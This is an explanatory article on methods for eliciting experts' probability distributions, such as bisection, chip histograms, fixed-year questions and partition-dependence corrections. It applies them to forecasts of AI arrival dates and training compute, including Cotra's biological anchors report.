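An analyst can also compare the uncertain event with a gamble with known odds. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) describes offering a meteorologist a choice between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 50 red and 50 white balls is red. A meteorologist who chooses the urn thinks the chance of rain is below 50%. The analyst changes the mix of balls until the meteorologist finds the two bets equally good, and the share of red balls is then the meteorologist's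 probability of rain.

A probability wheel serves the same purpose. It is a disc with a spinner and a coloured sector whose size the analyst can adjust. To find a date, the analyst keeps the sector fixed and varies the year. With a quarter of the disc coloured orange, the forecaster chooses between a prize if the spinner lands on orange and the same prize if the capability arrives by, say, 2040. The year at which the forecaster has no preference is the lower quartile. The analyst can find it without knowing the median, so an error in the median does not carry over to the quartile.

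The drawback is that many people would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones. Suppose the wheel is half orange and the forecaster dislikes betting on AI. A bet on "by year X" then seems as good as the wheel only if its chance is better than even, so the forecaster names a year later than their true median. If the bet is on "after year X", the same dislike makes the year too early. Baillon found that comparing exchangeable events avoids this problem. When both bets concern the same quantity, a dislike of betting on it affects both equally.

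His experiment also showed that this method depends on an assumption that may fail. Two equally likely halves each have a probability of one-half only if a person's probabilities add up to 100%, and they may not. For example, a forecaster might find bets on four intervals equally attractive and still prefer a bet on a wheel that is one-quarter orange to any of them. Taken literally, those choices imply that the four probabilities add up to less than 100%.

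When forecasters make real bets on dates, a bet on an early arrival can pay out sooner, so an impatient forecaster may choose it for that reason alone. The analyst can promise to pay all winnings on the same distant date, or ask which side is more likely instead of offering a bet.

### The adaptive version in inflation surveys

Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025), in *A choice-based approach to the measurement of inflation expectations*, turned bisection into an automatic questionnaire for the general public. Respondents first give the lowest and highest inflation rates they consider possible over the next year. The computer splits that range in half, and the respondent picks the more likely half. The next dividing line is halfway between the current line and the nearest earlier line on the chosen side, or the end of the range if there is no earlier line on that side. The search stops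 when the last two lines are less than 1.5 percentage points apart, and the latest line is taken as the median. Two more searches, one on each side of the median, find the quartiles.

In their example, a respondent with limits of 0% and 20% makes seven choices:

| Looking for | Ranges offered | Likelier range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0–10% or 10–20% | Higher | |
| | 0–15% or 15–20% | Lower | |
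| | 0–12.5% or 12.5–20% | Lower | 11.25% |
| Lower quartile | 0–5.63% or 5.63–11.25% | Higher | |
| | 0–8.44% or 8.44–11.25% | Lower | 7.03% |
| Upper quartile | 11.25–15.63% or 15.63–20% | Lower | |
| | 11.25–13.44% or 13.44–20% | Lower | 12.34% |

The respondent's choices show only that the median is between 10% and 12.5%. The computer reports the midpoint, 11.25%, without asking the respondent to compare the ranges on either side of it. In slides with the same title, Kieren, Goldfayn-Frank and Trautmann (2024) added one more question to the example. The respondent said that inflation was more likely to be above 11.25% than below it, which raised the reported median to 11.875%.

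Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues tried the method on 405 people in Britain in September 2023 and 2,015 in the United States in November 2024. Other respondents assigned percentages to a fixed set of inflation ranges, as in the New York Federal Reserve's consumer survey. The two groups found their tasks about equally difficult. In the American survey, the comparisons took 167 seconds and the fixed ranges took 183. The comparisons also agreed better with people's earlier answers. In the American survey, the correlation between a respondent's single best forecast and the mean of their distribution was 0.75 with comparisons and 0.20 with fixed ranges.

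The distributions from comparisons were much narrower, with an average standard deviation of 1.46 points in Britain against 3.78 with the New York ranges. People are often overprecise, so this could be a fault. The researchers tested this with an experiment in which they knew the right answer. Participants saw 20 numbers drawn from a set of 100 and then gave a distribution for another draw from the full set. The typical standard deviation was almost exactly right with comparisons and too large with fixed ranges. This is good evidence that the method can record what people have learned from a sample. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of AI, where an expert may be overprecise because of their beliefs rather than how the analyst asked.

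With comparisons, participants in the experiment underestimated the chance of a negative number by about 3 percentage points for one set of numbers, where the true chance was 21%, and by about 10 for the other, where it was 26%. The researchers attribute this to a reluctance to name a negative number as the minimum. Later choices can't correct a minimum that is too high or a maximum that is too low. In an AI survey, for example, an expert who names 2030 as the earliest possible year can't give any probability to 2028.

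At least a tenth of the Americans who used the method made no comparisons, because their limits were so close together that the stopping rule applied at once. The limits alone therefore determined their medians and quartiles. For example, limits of 2% and 4% would give a median of 3% and quartiles of 2.5% and 3.5%. To avoid this, an analyst needs a stopping rule whose threshold shrinks with the respondent's range.

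A simple choice also doesn't show how sure the respondent was. Someone who thinks the higher range is slightly more likely gives the same answer as someone who is almost certain of it. In *An expert opinion elicitation method based on binary search and Bayesian intervals*, Firmino and López Droguett (2015) therefore have experts choose the more likely range at each step and state how credible they find that choice. Each step then yields more information, but the expert has to think in percentages again.

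### How errors pass down the chain

Every split after the first concerns only part of the range. A forecaster with a median of 2045 finds the upper quartile by dividing the years after 2045 into two equally likely parts. This judgment is conditional on the capability not having arrived by the end of 2045. By then the forecaster would have learned something new, perhaps that today's methods had stalled or that governments had stopped the largest training runs. A forecaster who simply extends their present expectations by a few years will put the upper quartile too early. The analyst can avoid the word "if" by asking whether the capability is more likely to arrive in 2046–2060 or after 2060, but to answer well, the forecaster still has to imagine why it had not arrived by the end of 2045.

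Mistakes in these splits multiply. Suppose the median is right, but whenever the forecaster splits a range, the outer part holds 60% of its probability instead of 50%. Each outer quarter then holds 60% of one-half, or 30%, which leaves 40% between the quartiles. If the forecaster makes the same mistake when splitting the outer quarters, each outermost part holds 60% of 30%, or 18%, which leaves 64% between them. After k splits on each side of the median, the central interval should hold 1 − 0.5ᵏ of the probability but holds 1 − 0.6ᵏ.

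| Splits on each side | Central interval should hold | Central interval really holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 78.4% |

The gap in percentage points shrinks at the third split, but the relative error in the tails grows. The probability outside the interval is 1.2 times what it should be after one split and 1.7 times after three.

A wrong median instead shifts the interval between the quartiles. If the stated median is really the 60% quantile and the later splits are perfect, the stated quartiles fall at the 30% and 80% quantiles. The interval between them still holds half the probability, but it is too high.

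In a policy brief of the same name, Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues concede that nobody can prevent an early error from affecting later questions, though they say it is unclear whether this is worse than the errors people make with fixed ranges. They suggest a stricter stopping rule, especially for the median, so that the search can recover from a mistake, but the recovery is only partial. Suppose the respondent's true median is 8%, but they mistakenly say that inflation is more likely to be above 10% than below it. Every later dividing line will be above 10%, so more questions can bring the answer back down towards 10% but never to 8%.

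Mistakes are most likely near the end of each search, where the two ranges seem about equally likely and people may answer at random. These mistakes have little effect because the remaining range is small. The brief suggests adding an "equally likely" button, which would let respondents stop there.

### The last interval and "never"

The final interval, which holds the top quarter of the probability, is often too wide to be informative. In the inflation example it runs from 12.34% to 20%, and spreading the probability evenly over it gives an average of about 16.2% within the interval. The respondent may have named 20% only as a remote possibility. If they expect values in the interval to average 13.5%, the even spread raises the mean of the whole distribution by about 0.7 percentage points. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues recommend splitting such an interval again at the 87.5% quantile.

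With AI dates, the last interval may have no end. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of arrival by 2050, 20% for later years and 30% for "never". This forecaster has no upper quartile, because their probability of arrival never reaches 75%. If the analyst offers 2075 as the upper quartile, the forecaster will choose the later side, because "after 2075 or never" has a probability of at least 30% and the years from 2050 to 2075 have at most 20%. They will choose the later side for every other year too. If the computer treats 2100 as the upper limit and stops when its lines are less than two years apart, it will go through 2075, 2087, 2093 and 2096 and still report an upper quartile of 2098.

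If the forecaster assumes instead that "after 2075" excludes "never", the answers describe a distribution conditional on the event happening, and the analyst may not know it. The question has to state whether "after 2075" includes "never". A separate question about whether the event will ever happen, like the one in LEAP, solves the problem but requires a percentage. An analyst who wants forecasters to make only comparisons could use the probability wheel for that question.

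### The scale sets the starting point

The midpoint of a range depends on the scale. Suppose an expert is sure that training some future system will take between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ FLOP. The arithmetic midpoint is about 5 × 10³⁵ FLOP, and the logarithmic one is 10³¹, which is 50,000 times smaller. If the first question splits the range at the arithmetic midpoint, nearly all of the ten powers of ten fall below the dividing line, and only about a third of one power falls above it. An expert whose median is near 10³¹ would have to answer "lower" 16 times before the line reached that value, whereas on the logarithmic scale the line starts there.

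The stopping rule has to use the same scale. If the search stops when two lines are less than half a power of ten apart, the logarithmic version needs four questions to find the median.

Dates raise the same issue. For a capability that will take between 1 and 100 years, the first dividing line is about 50 years away on the ordinary scale and 10 years away on a logarithmic one. Counting from late 2026, the starting point is near 2077 or near 2036.

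An expert with firm views would reach nearly the same median from either starting point. The choice matters for people who are unsure, because a dividing line can act as an anchor and random answers produce a distribution centred on the starting point. In the British inflation survey, most people's means were much closer to their minimum than to their maximum, so Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues could rule out that respondents were guessing at random. The same check would work for compute if the analyst measures the distances on the scale used to generate the questions.

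### Bisection against direct questions

The two main head-to-head comparisons disagree. In *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables* (Hora, Hora and Dodd, 1992), scientists and engineers taking part in a formal risk assessment of nuclear power stations received training, then gave distributions for quantities from an almanac. They used bisection and a direct method, in which the analyst fixes the values and the expert gives probabilities. The results differed little, though bisection was slightly better calibrated.

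Earlier studies had found strong results in the opposite direction. Hora and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in how researchers obtained the end points of the distributions. If they are right, how an analyst sets the end points may matter more than the choice between bisection and direct questions. This fits the trouble with negative numbers in the inflation experiment. Hora and colleagues also found evidence that logarithmic scales may improve calibration.

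In *Empirical comparison of subjective probability elicitation methods* (Wright, 1988), second-year graduate business students used both methods, with software that drew a histogram of their answers. Direct questions gave significantly more accurate probabilities and were more acceptable to the students. These students already understood subjective probability and knew the subject of the questions, so they had little to gain from avoiding percentages. AI researchers may be more like them than like the general public. But the nuclear scientists were also trained in probability, and bisection did not make their answers worse.

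Researchers also disagree about the order of the questions. Winkler and colleagues recommend asking about the extremes first, as the IDEA protocol does, yet they cite a 1975 study by Selvidge that found better calibration when people gave the central quantiles first. Bisection mixes the two orders, because people give the limits first, then the median, and then the quantiles on either side of it.

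This method has had mixed results in practice. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes how the drug company GSK used SHELF in more than 30 studies during 2015 and 2016. The first experts gave a median and quartiles for quantities such as a drug's true effect. Some did not really understand quartiles, and their answers at times implied U-shaped distributions, with most of the probability near the two ends. When the experts reviewed these curves, they said the curves did not represent their beliefs at all.

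An expert can easily produce such a curve by accident. Someone forecasting AI might give limits of 2027 and 2070 and a median of 2045, then name 2030 and 2065 as the quartiles, treating them as the ends of a reasonable range. The first quarter of the probability then falls in three years and the last in five, while the two middle quarters cover 15 and 20 years. The density is about 8 percentage points a year at the start, less than 2 in the middle and 5 at the end.

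Training helped GSK's experts, but some distributions still didn't match their beliefs, and the company came to prefer having experts build a histogram out of chips. In a 2011 trial at Dstl, four analysts used bisection to estimate the road distance between Wembley Stadium and Old Trafford, and they said they had struggled at first to understand what the quartiles meant. In both cases people had to place the quartiles themselves. Respondents in the inflation surveys only had to choose between two ranges, which may be why they found the task no harder than the alternative.

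### Checking the finished intervals

A facilitator can check the finished intervals by offering the expert bets between them. SHELF's usual check compares neighbouring intervals, but the expert already made those comparisons to produce the intervals. Comparing the first quarter with the last is a new test because the expert has never weighed them against each other. Dstl also suggests comparing the middle two quarters as a pair with the outer two, which makes errors easier to notice. In the earlier example, where each outer quarter actually held 30% of the probability, neighbouring intervals differed by only 10 points, but the outer pair would hold 60% and the middle pair 40%, a difference of 20 points.

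Some U-shaped distributions reflect what the expert believes. Dallow and colleagues found that a curve with two peaks sometimes described experts' views best, for example when a drug might work well or hardly at all. A forecaster might likewise expect AGI either within a few years or only after a long delay. The facilitator should therefore ask why the middle years are less likely, and can move the quartiles if the expert has no reason.

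Surveys have no facilitator, but a computer can show respondents what their answers imply. In the American inflation survey, Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues showed each respondent the median from their own answers, without saying where it came from, and asked whether inflation was about equally likely to be higher or lower. Among those who had made comparisons, 60% agreed. The other 40% rejected their own median, but they split evenly between "higher" and "lower", which suggests that the method didn't push medians in one direction.

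## Naming the values and asking for probabilities: bins, chips and fixed years

In a fixed-value question, the analyst names the values, and the expert only has to say how likely the quantity is to fall in a given range. This avoids the difficulty GSK's experts had with quartiles. Dallow and colleagues found the version with chips more intuitive for experts and less prone to misunderstanding. The expert can also see the distribution form while answering, and the analyst can later score each range as a separate yes-or-no forecast.

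### Histograms and chips

In the histogram method, the expert gives each bin a percentage, as in SPIES. In the "roulette" method, the expert instead stacks a fixed number of chips on a grid with one column per bin, and each chip represents an equal share of the probability. In MATCH, the user chooses the number of bins and the height of the grid, and the software fits a standard curve to the stacks.

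Suppose an expert has 20 chips, worth 5% each, for the compute needed to train some future system:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 1 | 5% |
| 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 3 | 20% |
| 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ | 5 | 45% |
| 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ | 5 | 70% |
| 10³⁰ to 10³¹ | 3 | 85% |
| 10³¹ to 10³² | 2 | 95% |
| 10³² to 10³³ | 1 | 100% |
| 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 0 | 100% |

The analyst can read quantiles from the running total without mentioning them to the expert. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin on the logarithmic scale, the median is about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the quartiles are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰.

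Chips are coarse, so an expert who sees a 2% chance of a value above 10³³ has to report either 0% or 5%. GSK also found that experts who had seen many normal distributions in statistical training felt obliged to build a symmetrical bell. Its trainers therefore show lopsided examples as well, and its facilitators ask about the tails.

For the group forecast, GSK switches to SHELF's probability method. The facilitator names three values, and the experts agree on the probability that the quantity is below each. GSK found this better suited to a discussion than moving chips. MATCH offers the same method and a hybrid, in which the user gives a median and then the probabilities of two ranges. Neither probability can exceed 50%.

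Bins are also the usual format for continuous quantities in forecasting tournaments, according to *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. The organisers can apply an ordinary scoring rule to the bin that contains the outcome. If the system in the example needs 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the expert's logarithmic loss is 1.4 because they gave that bin 25%. If it needs 3 × 10³³, the loss is infinite because they left that bin empty. A single chip there would have limited the loss to 3.

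### Fixed years

For dates, analysts often ask directly for cumulative probabilities, such as the chance that the capability arrives by 2035, by 2045 and by 2055. This format needs no separate option for "never", because if forecasters put the chance of "never" at 30%, their answers level off at 70%. The analyst also knows the latest date on which each question can resolve. A forecast of 20% by 2030 can be scored by the end of 2030, whereas it may take decades to score a median of 2050.

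Deadlines complicate scoring, however. A question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline. If a site averaged scores over only the days before the question resolved, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site prevents this by averaging over the whole planned period, with a score of zero for every day after an early resolution.

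### One contract per range

A range market has one contract for each bin, which pays out if the outcome falls there. Traders set the price of each contract, and people read that price as the bin's probability. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* is a small play-money market on a question from LEAP. It has ten bins, each five percentage points wide, and an eleventh answer, "Other", for everything above 50%.

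In one snapshot, the prices of the four bins below 20% added up to 44%. The most likely of these was 10–15%, at 16%, while "Other" was at 20%. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the median is about 24% of work hours, compared with the LEAP experts' 18%. In a market this small, a single trader could have set several of the prices. "Other" covers half the scale, so the prices don't show whether 55% is more likely than 90%.

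### The 2020 timelines thread

In August 2020, LessWrong, an online forum where many members discuss AI risk, hosted a thread for people to post distributions for the arrival of human-level AGI. Participants built their distributions in Elicit, a tool made by the research organisation Ought. They entered the two ends of an interval and its probability, repeated this for other intervals, and saw the resulting curve. The range ran from 2021 to 2100, and participants could also put probability on "after 2100", which included "never".

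Fourteen people shared forecasts. The organisers averaged them, giving more weight to comments with more votes. The combined forecast had a median of June 2047 and a peak in November 2033. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100.

Many participants linked each interval to an assumption about how AGI would come about, and the organisers sorted these assumptions into groups. Participants who considered AGI built with existing methods typically placed it between 2023 and 2033, and those who considered AGI after new breakthroughs placed it between 2035 and 2060. Participants reserved the period after 2100 for cases where AGI proves too hard, a catastrophe stops research, or people decide not to build it.

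Ethan Perez, an AI researcher, gave a 25% probability to AGI arriving through existing techniques between 2024 and 2037. He got that figure by multiplying his probabilities for three successive stages (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2). He spread most of the remaining probability evenly over the century and left 15% for after 2100.

Because the intervals came with reasons, readers could dispute particular numbers. Ben Pace, one of the organisers, at first gave 30% to a world that settles into a stable state where nobody can build AGI alone. A reader called that wildly optimistic, and Pace cut it to 15%, which now also included the collapse of civilisation. The format also made it easy to propose bets. One participant gave AGI before 2030 a 39% chance and another gave it 5%, so a third person suggested a bet at the midpoint, 22%. The participant who gave 39% pointed out that if he won, he might not be alive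 to collect or might have little need for the money.

The thread also showed how a tool can distort a forecast. Perez later found that Elicit's smoothing had made the tail of his distribution decline, although he had meant it to be flat. Pace had accidentally put some of his probability between 2080 and 2100 instead of after 2100. The question did not define "human-level AGI". The organisers thought this worked well because it exposed differences in interpretation, but the 2047 median therefore combines answers to somewhat different questions.

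### Shaping a curve on Metaculus

Metaculus added questions about numbers and dates in December 2016. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) explains that forecasters spread a fixed amount of probability over a range and earn more points the more of it they put on the value that occurs. According to Metaculus, forecasters on the current site drag a slider to change the shape of a bell curve, rather than typing in a percentage for each bin, and can combine up to four curves with different weights.

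Each end of the range is either open, meaning forecasters can place some probability beyond it, or closed, meaning they can't. Metaculus gives the example of a question about when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly. Its range ended on 29 March 2022 and no booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as later than that date.

When Metaculus introduced open ends, forecasters could not set the outside share by hand. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* explains that the site calculated it from the part of the curve beyond the range. This was awkward for anyone who thought an event would happen either soon or never. To put 20% beyond 2100 with a single curve, they had to widen it or move it to the right, which also changed their forecast for the 2030s. Metaculus' *New feature* announced that forecasters could combine several curves, which largely solves the problem. A forecaster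 can centre one curve on the 2030s with a weight of 80%, and another well beyond 2100 with a weight of 20%. Other tools let forecasters enter the outside share directly, such as the drawing mode described in Swift Centre's *When a question is in Forecasting*, which accepts a percentage for each end.

Metaculus uses the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so higher is better. For an outcome inside the range, the score depends on the forecast's density at that point. The site adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, so a forecaster who gave the true date no density gets about −4.6 instead of minus infinity. For an outcome outside the range, Metaculus scores the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end, as it would for a yes-or-no question. If a forecaster put 20% beyond 2100 and the event had not happened by then, the score would be the logarithm of 0.2, or −1.6.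 Metaculus can therefore settle such a question in 2100 without knowing whether the event will ever happen, but forecasters get no credit for distinguishing 2110 from "never".

### The pull towards equal shares

The probabilities people give depend partly on how the analyst divides the range into bins. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen demonstrated this partition dependence in five studies, reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every bin the same probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe. The bias affected judgments about both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

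Earlier researchers had noticed something similar with fault trees, diagrams that list the ways a system can fail. They proposed that people think more readily of listed causes, interpret vague categories differently, or take the list as a hint about the expected answer. Fox and Clemen found that these explanations could not fully account for their results.

Clemen and Canan Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), describe the bias as a weighted average of a person's own view and equal shares. In a simple version, if someone believes that a region has probability p, and the region takes up k of the n bins, then

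reported probability = (1 − λ) × p + λ × k/n

where λ is how far the person leans towards equal shares. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a capability will arrive in 2070 or later, or never, and leans 30% of the way. If this region is one bin of five, they report 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 13%. If the analyst splits it into 2070–2084, 2085–2099 and "2100 or later, or never", it takes up three bins of seven, and the forecaster reports 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 43%, or about 20%.

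The other bins change too:

| Arrival | Belief | Report with five bins | Report with seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| 2035–2044 | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| 2045–2054 | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 2055–2069 | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 2070 or later, or never | 10% | 13% | 20% |

If probability is spread evenly inside each bin, the median moves from 2041 to 2043 with five bins and to 2044 with seven. The median changes fairly little, but the probability of a late arrival has doubled. Even a forecaster who considered a late arrival impossible would report a 6% chance of one with five bins and 13% with seven.

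Each question about a fixed year implicitly divides the future into two bins, before and after that year, so equal shares under the same model means 50% each. A forecaster who believes 20% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 70% by 2055 would report 29%, 50% and 64%. These answers are too high for early years and too low for late ones. The differences between them are also too small, at 21 and 14 points instead of 30 and 20, but they are more useful because their ratio is correct.

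The pull towards equal shares usually widens distributions, while overprecision narrows them, so the wider intervals that people produce with SPIES may come partly from one bias offsetting the other. The pull could be strong for AGI, since Fox and Clemen found more bias in people who knew less about the subject, and nobody knows much about when AGI will arrive.

### Markets and inflation surveys

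In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Craig Fox and Thomas Langer found the bias in market prices, even though traders can profit from each other's mistakes. *Partition-dependent framing effects in lab and field prediction markets*, an earlier version of the work, describes a laboratory market, a longer experiment with bets on basketball and the football World Cup, and trading in contracts on economic statistics. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the evidence also comes from informed traders at major financial institutions and nine years of horse racing.

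In the racing data, bettors gave long shots better chances when fewer horses ran. An equal share is 17% in a field of six but 8% in a field of twelve, so a weak horse gets a larger boost in the smaller field. The same effect could raise the prices of unlikely bins on Manifold. With 11 answers and a 30% lean toward equal shares, traders who believed a bin had a 2% chance would price it at about 4%.

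Inflation surveys give weaker evidence, but their format is closer to that of AI surveys. The New York Federal Reserve's consumer survey uses ten ranges, five for rising prices and five for falling prices, with the outermost starting at 12% in each direction. In Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues' British survey, these ranges gave an average standard deviation of 3.78 points, against 1.46 for comparisons.

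A modest pull towards equal shares could produce a gap of that size. Suppose a respondent expects inflation of about 4%, with a standard deviation of 1.46. If they lean 15% of the way towards equal shares, and the outermost ranges average 14% and −14%, their reported standard deviation rises to about 3.8. They also give falling prices a probability of 7.5%, even if they think prices can't fall. This calculation doesn't prove that partition dependence caused the gap, and the coarse ranges would add some width anyway. But it fits Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues' sampling experiment, where fixed ranges also made distributions too wide.

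### Choosing, varying and correcting the bins

An elicitor who uses fixed-value questions can still let forecasters choose the range, as in MATCH, or every interval, as in Elicit. If forecasters choose intervals they consider about equally likely, the pull towards equal shares does little harm, because equal shares are close to what they believe. But the method then resembles bisection and shares its problem of people setting limits too tightly. Forecasters may also choose too few intervals. A reader of the LessWrong thread suspected that this had caused an odd tail near 2100 in one curve.

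Another approach is to give different bins to different people at random and use the difference in their answers to estimate the bias. If half the respondents in the earlier example see five bins and half see seven, they report 13% and 20% for a late arrival. The average of 16% is still well above the 10% they believe. Between the two versions, the late region's equal share rises from 20% to 43%, an increase of 22.9 percentage points, while the reported probability rises by 6.9 points. Dividing 6.9 by 22.9 gives a lean of 30%. Subtracting 0.3 × 20% from the 13% report and dividing by 0.7 then gives 10%. The method assumes that the two groups hold the same beliefs on average and lean equally far, so it needs a large sample, and a panel of a dozen experts would be too small.

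*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) develops a fuller correction for online surveys and workbooks, where no interviewer is present. In its model, a reported probability is a weighted average of the expert's own probability, a value determined by the partition, and two anchors from answers to earlier questions. Prava and colleagues estimated the size of each bias by fitting the model to two sets of expert answers. The order of the questions mattered, as did whether they appeared on the same page. Anchoring persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, so Prava and colleagues recommend correcting the answers afterwards.

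For example, suppose an expert believes a capability is 70% likely by 2055 and has just answered 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. Say the expert's belief has a weight of 70%, the equal share of 50% has a weight of 15%, and the earlier answers have weights of 5% and 10%, respectively. The expert then reports 49 + 7.5 + 1.5 + 5, or 63%. An analyst who knows the weights can subtract the last three terms, which total 14, and divide the remaining 49 by 0.7 to recover 70%.

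The analyst has to estimate the weights from many people's answers, and those weights may not fit a particular expert. If someone reports 5% for one bin of five, correcting for a 30% lean gives (5 − 6)/0.7, or about −1.4%. A negative probability is impossible, so this expert must lean less than the group average. Such corrections are therefore safer for a group's average than for one expert's distribution.

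## Eliciting the parts and computing the rest: the case of compute needs

In all the methods described so far, forecasters estimate the quantity itself. When the quantity is the year in which AI transforms the economy, nobody has much relevant experience, but people may know more about the things that determine the date. A chip designer may know how fast computing is getting cheaper, an investor may have a view on what a company would pay for one training run, and an AI researcher may know how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute a task requires. An analyst using decomposition asks about these parts and computes a distribution for the date from the answers.

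Analysts can check forecasts of chip prices and spending against new data every year, but they can't check a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives. A reader who disagrees with one input can also replace it and recalculate. But the analyst has to write down a formula that connects the parts, and if it leaves out something important, good answers about the parts will still produce a bad distribution.

The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written when she was a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and when someone would be able to afford to train one as chips and algorithms improved.

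### Six guesses at the compute required

Cotra looked to biology for comparable amounts of computation, which she calls biological anchors. They are deliberate starting points, unlike the anchors that bias people's answers by accident.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a person's brain does while they grow up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra expected machines to learn less efficiently than children, so she raised the median to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold increase she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". She gave this multiplier a standard deviation of about five powers of ten, with a longer tail on the high side.

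The evolution anchor is all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, and that each brain did about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors assume that a transformative system will resemble today's neural networks. For these, Cotra used the formula

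training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of its own experience. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, which she centred on 3 × 10¹⁴. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a network of that size, with α around 0.8.

H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience that goes into each data point. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. A model that has to learn how to pick up new skills may need months of experience for each data point. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and divided its range into short (1 second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to 1.7 weeks) and long (up to 32 years) horizons. Within each, she spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic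 scale.

The last one, the genome anchor, uses the same formula with long horizons but replaces the parameter count with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10⁸.

Some of these distributions gave a noticeable probability to amounts of compute that companies had already used. AlphaStar, a game-playing system from 2019, took about 10²³ FLOP to train and wasn't transformative. Cotra removed all probability below 10²³ FLOP and some of it between 10²³ and 10²⁷, reasoning that companies would probably have built TAI already if so little compute were enough. This eliminated about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

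| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Higher | 10% |

### Mixing the anchors

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor is the right one. She first judged it 90% likely that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would. She then divided the 80% among the five anchors that require less compute than the evolution anchor. The 10% left after the initial 90% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute and other inputs to AI.

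The combined distribution is the weighted sum of the separate ones. If Gᵢ(x) is the probability that the requirement is at most x under anchor i, and wᵢ is that anchor's weight, then

G(x) = w₁G₁(x) + w₂G₂(x) + … + w₆G₆(x)

The resulting distribution spans more than 20 powers of ten, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out. It is this wide because Cotra thinks one anchor is right and doesn't know which. Averaging the anchors' exponents instead would give a much narrower distribution around a compromise she may not believe in.

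The three anchors that require the least compute have a combined weight of 35%, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The 50% point therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, at around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The partition dependence that Fox and Clemen found could affect these weights. Cotra admits that she divided the horizons somewhat arbitrarily, and the neural-network hypothesis takes up three of the seven rows in the table. Someone who leaned towards giving each row an equal share would give the hypothesis more weight as three rows than as one. An analyst could test for this by first asking for the weight of the three rows together, which is 65% in Cotra's table.

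### From compute to a probability for each year

To get dates, Cotra forecast how much compute would be available for the largest training run each year by multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar. For 2025 she assumed $1 billion and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms also reduce the requirement over time, and the simplest way to include this is to count it as extra compute. If algorithms have halved the requirement since 2020, each FLOP counts as two 2020 FLOP. Compute measured this way is called effective compute. The probability that TAI is affordable by a given year is the probability that the 2020 requirement is no higher than that year's effective compute.

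A simplified example with two invented anchors shows the steps. Suppose the compute requirement is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP under anchor A, and from 10³² to 10⁴⁰ FLOP under anchor B. An expert gives 50% weight to A, 40% to B and 10% to neither being right. Effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and grows tenfold every three years.

| Year | Effective compute (FLOP) | Enough under A | Enough under B | Overall |
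|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10³⁰ | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| 2044 | 10³³ | 83% | 13% | 47% |
| 2050 | 10³⁵ | 100% | 38% | 65% |
| 2065 | 10⁴⁰ | 100% | 100% | 90% |

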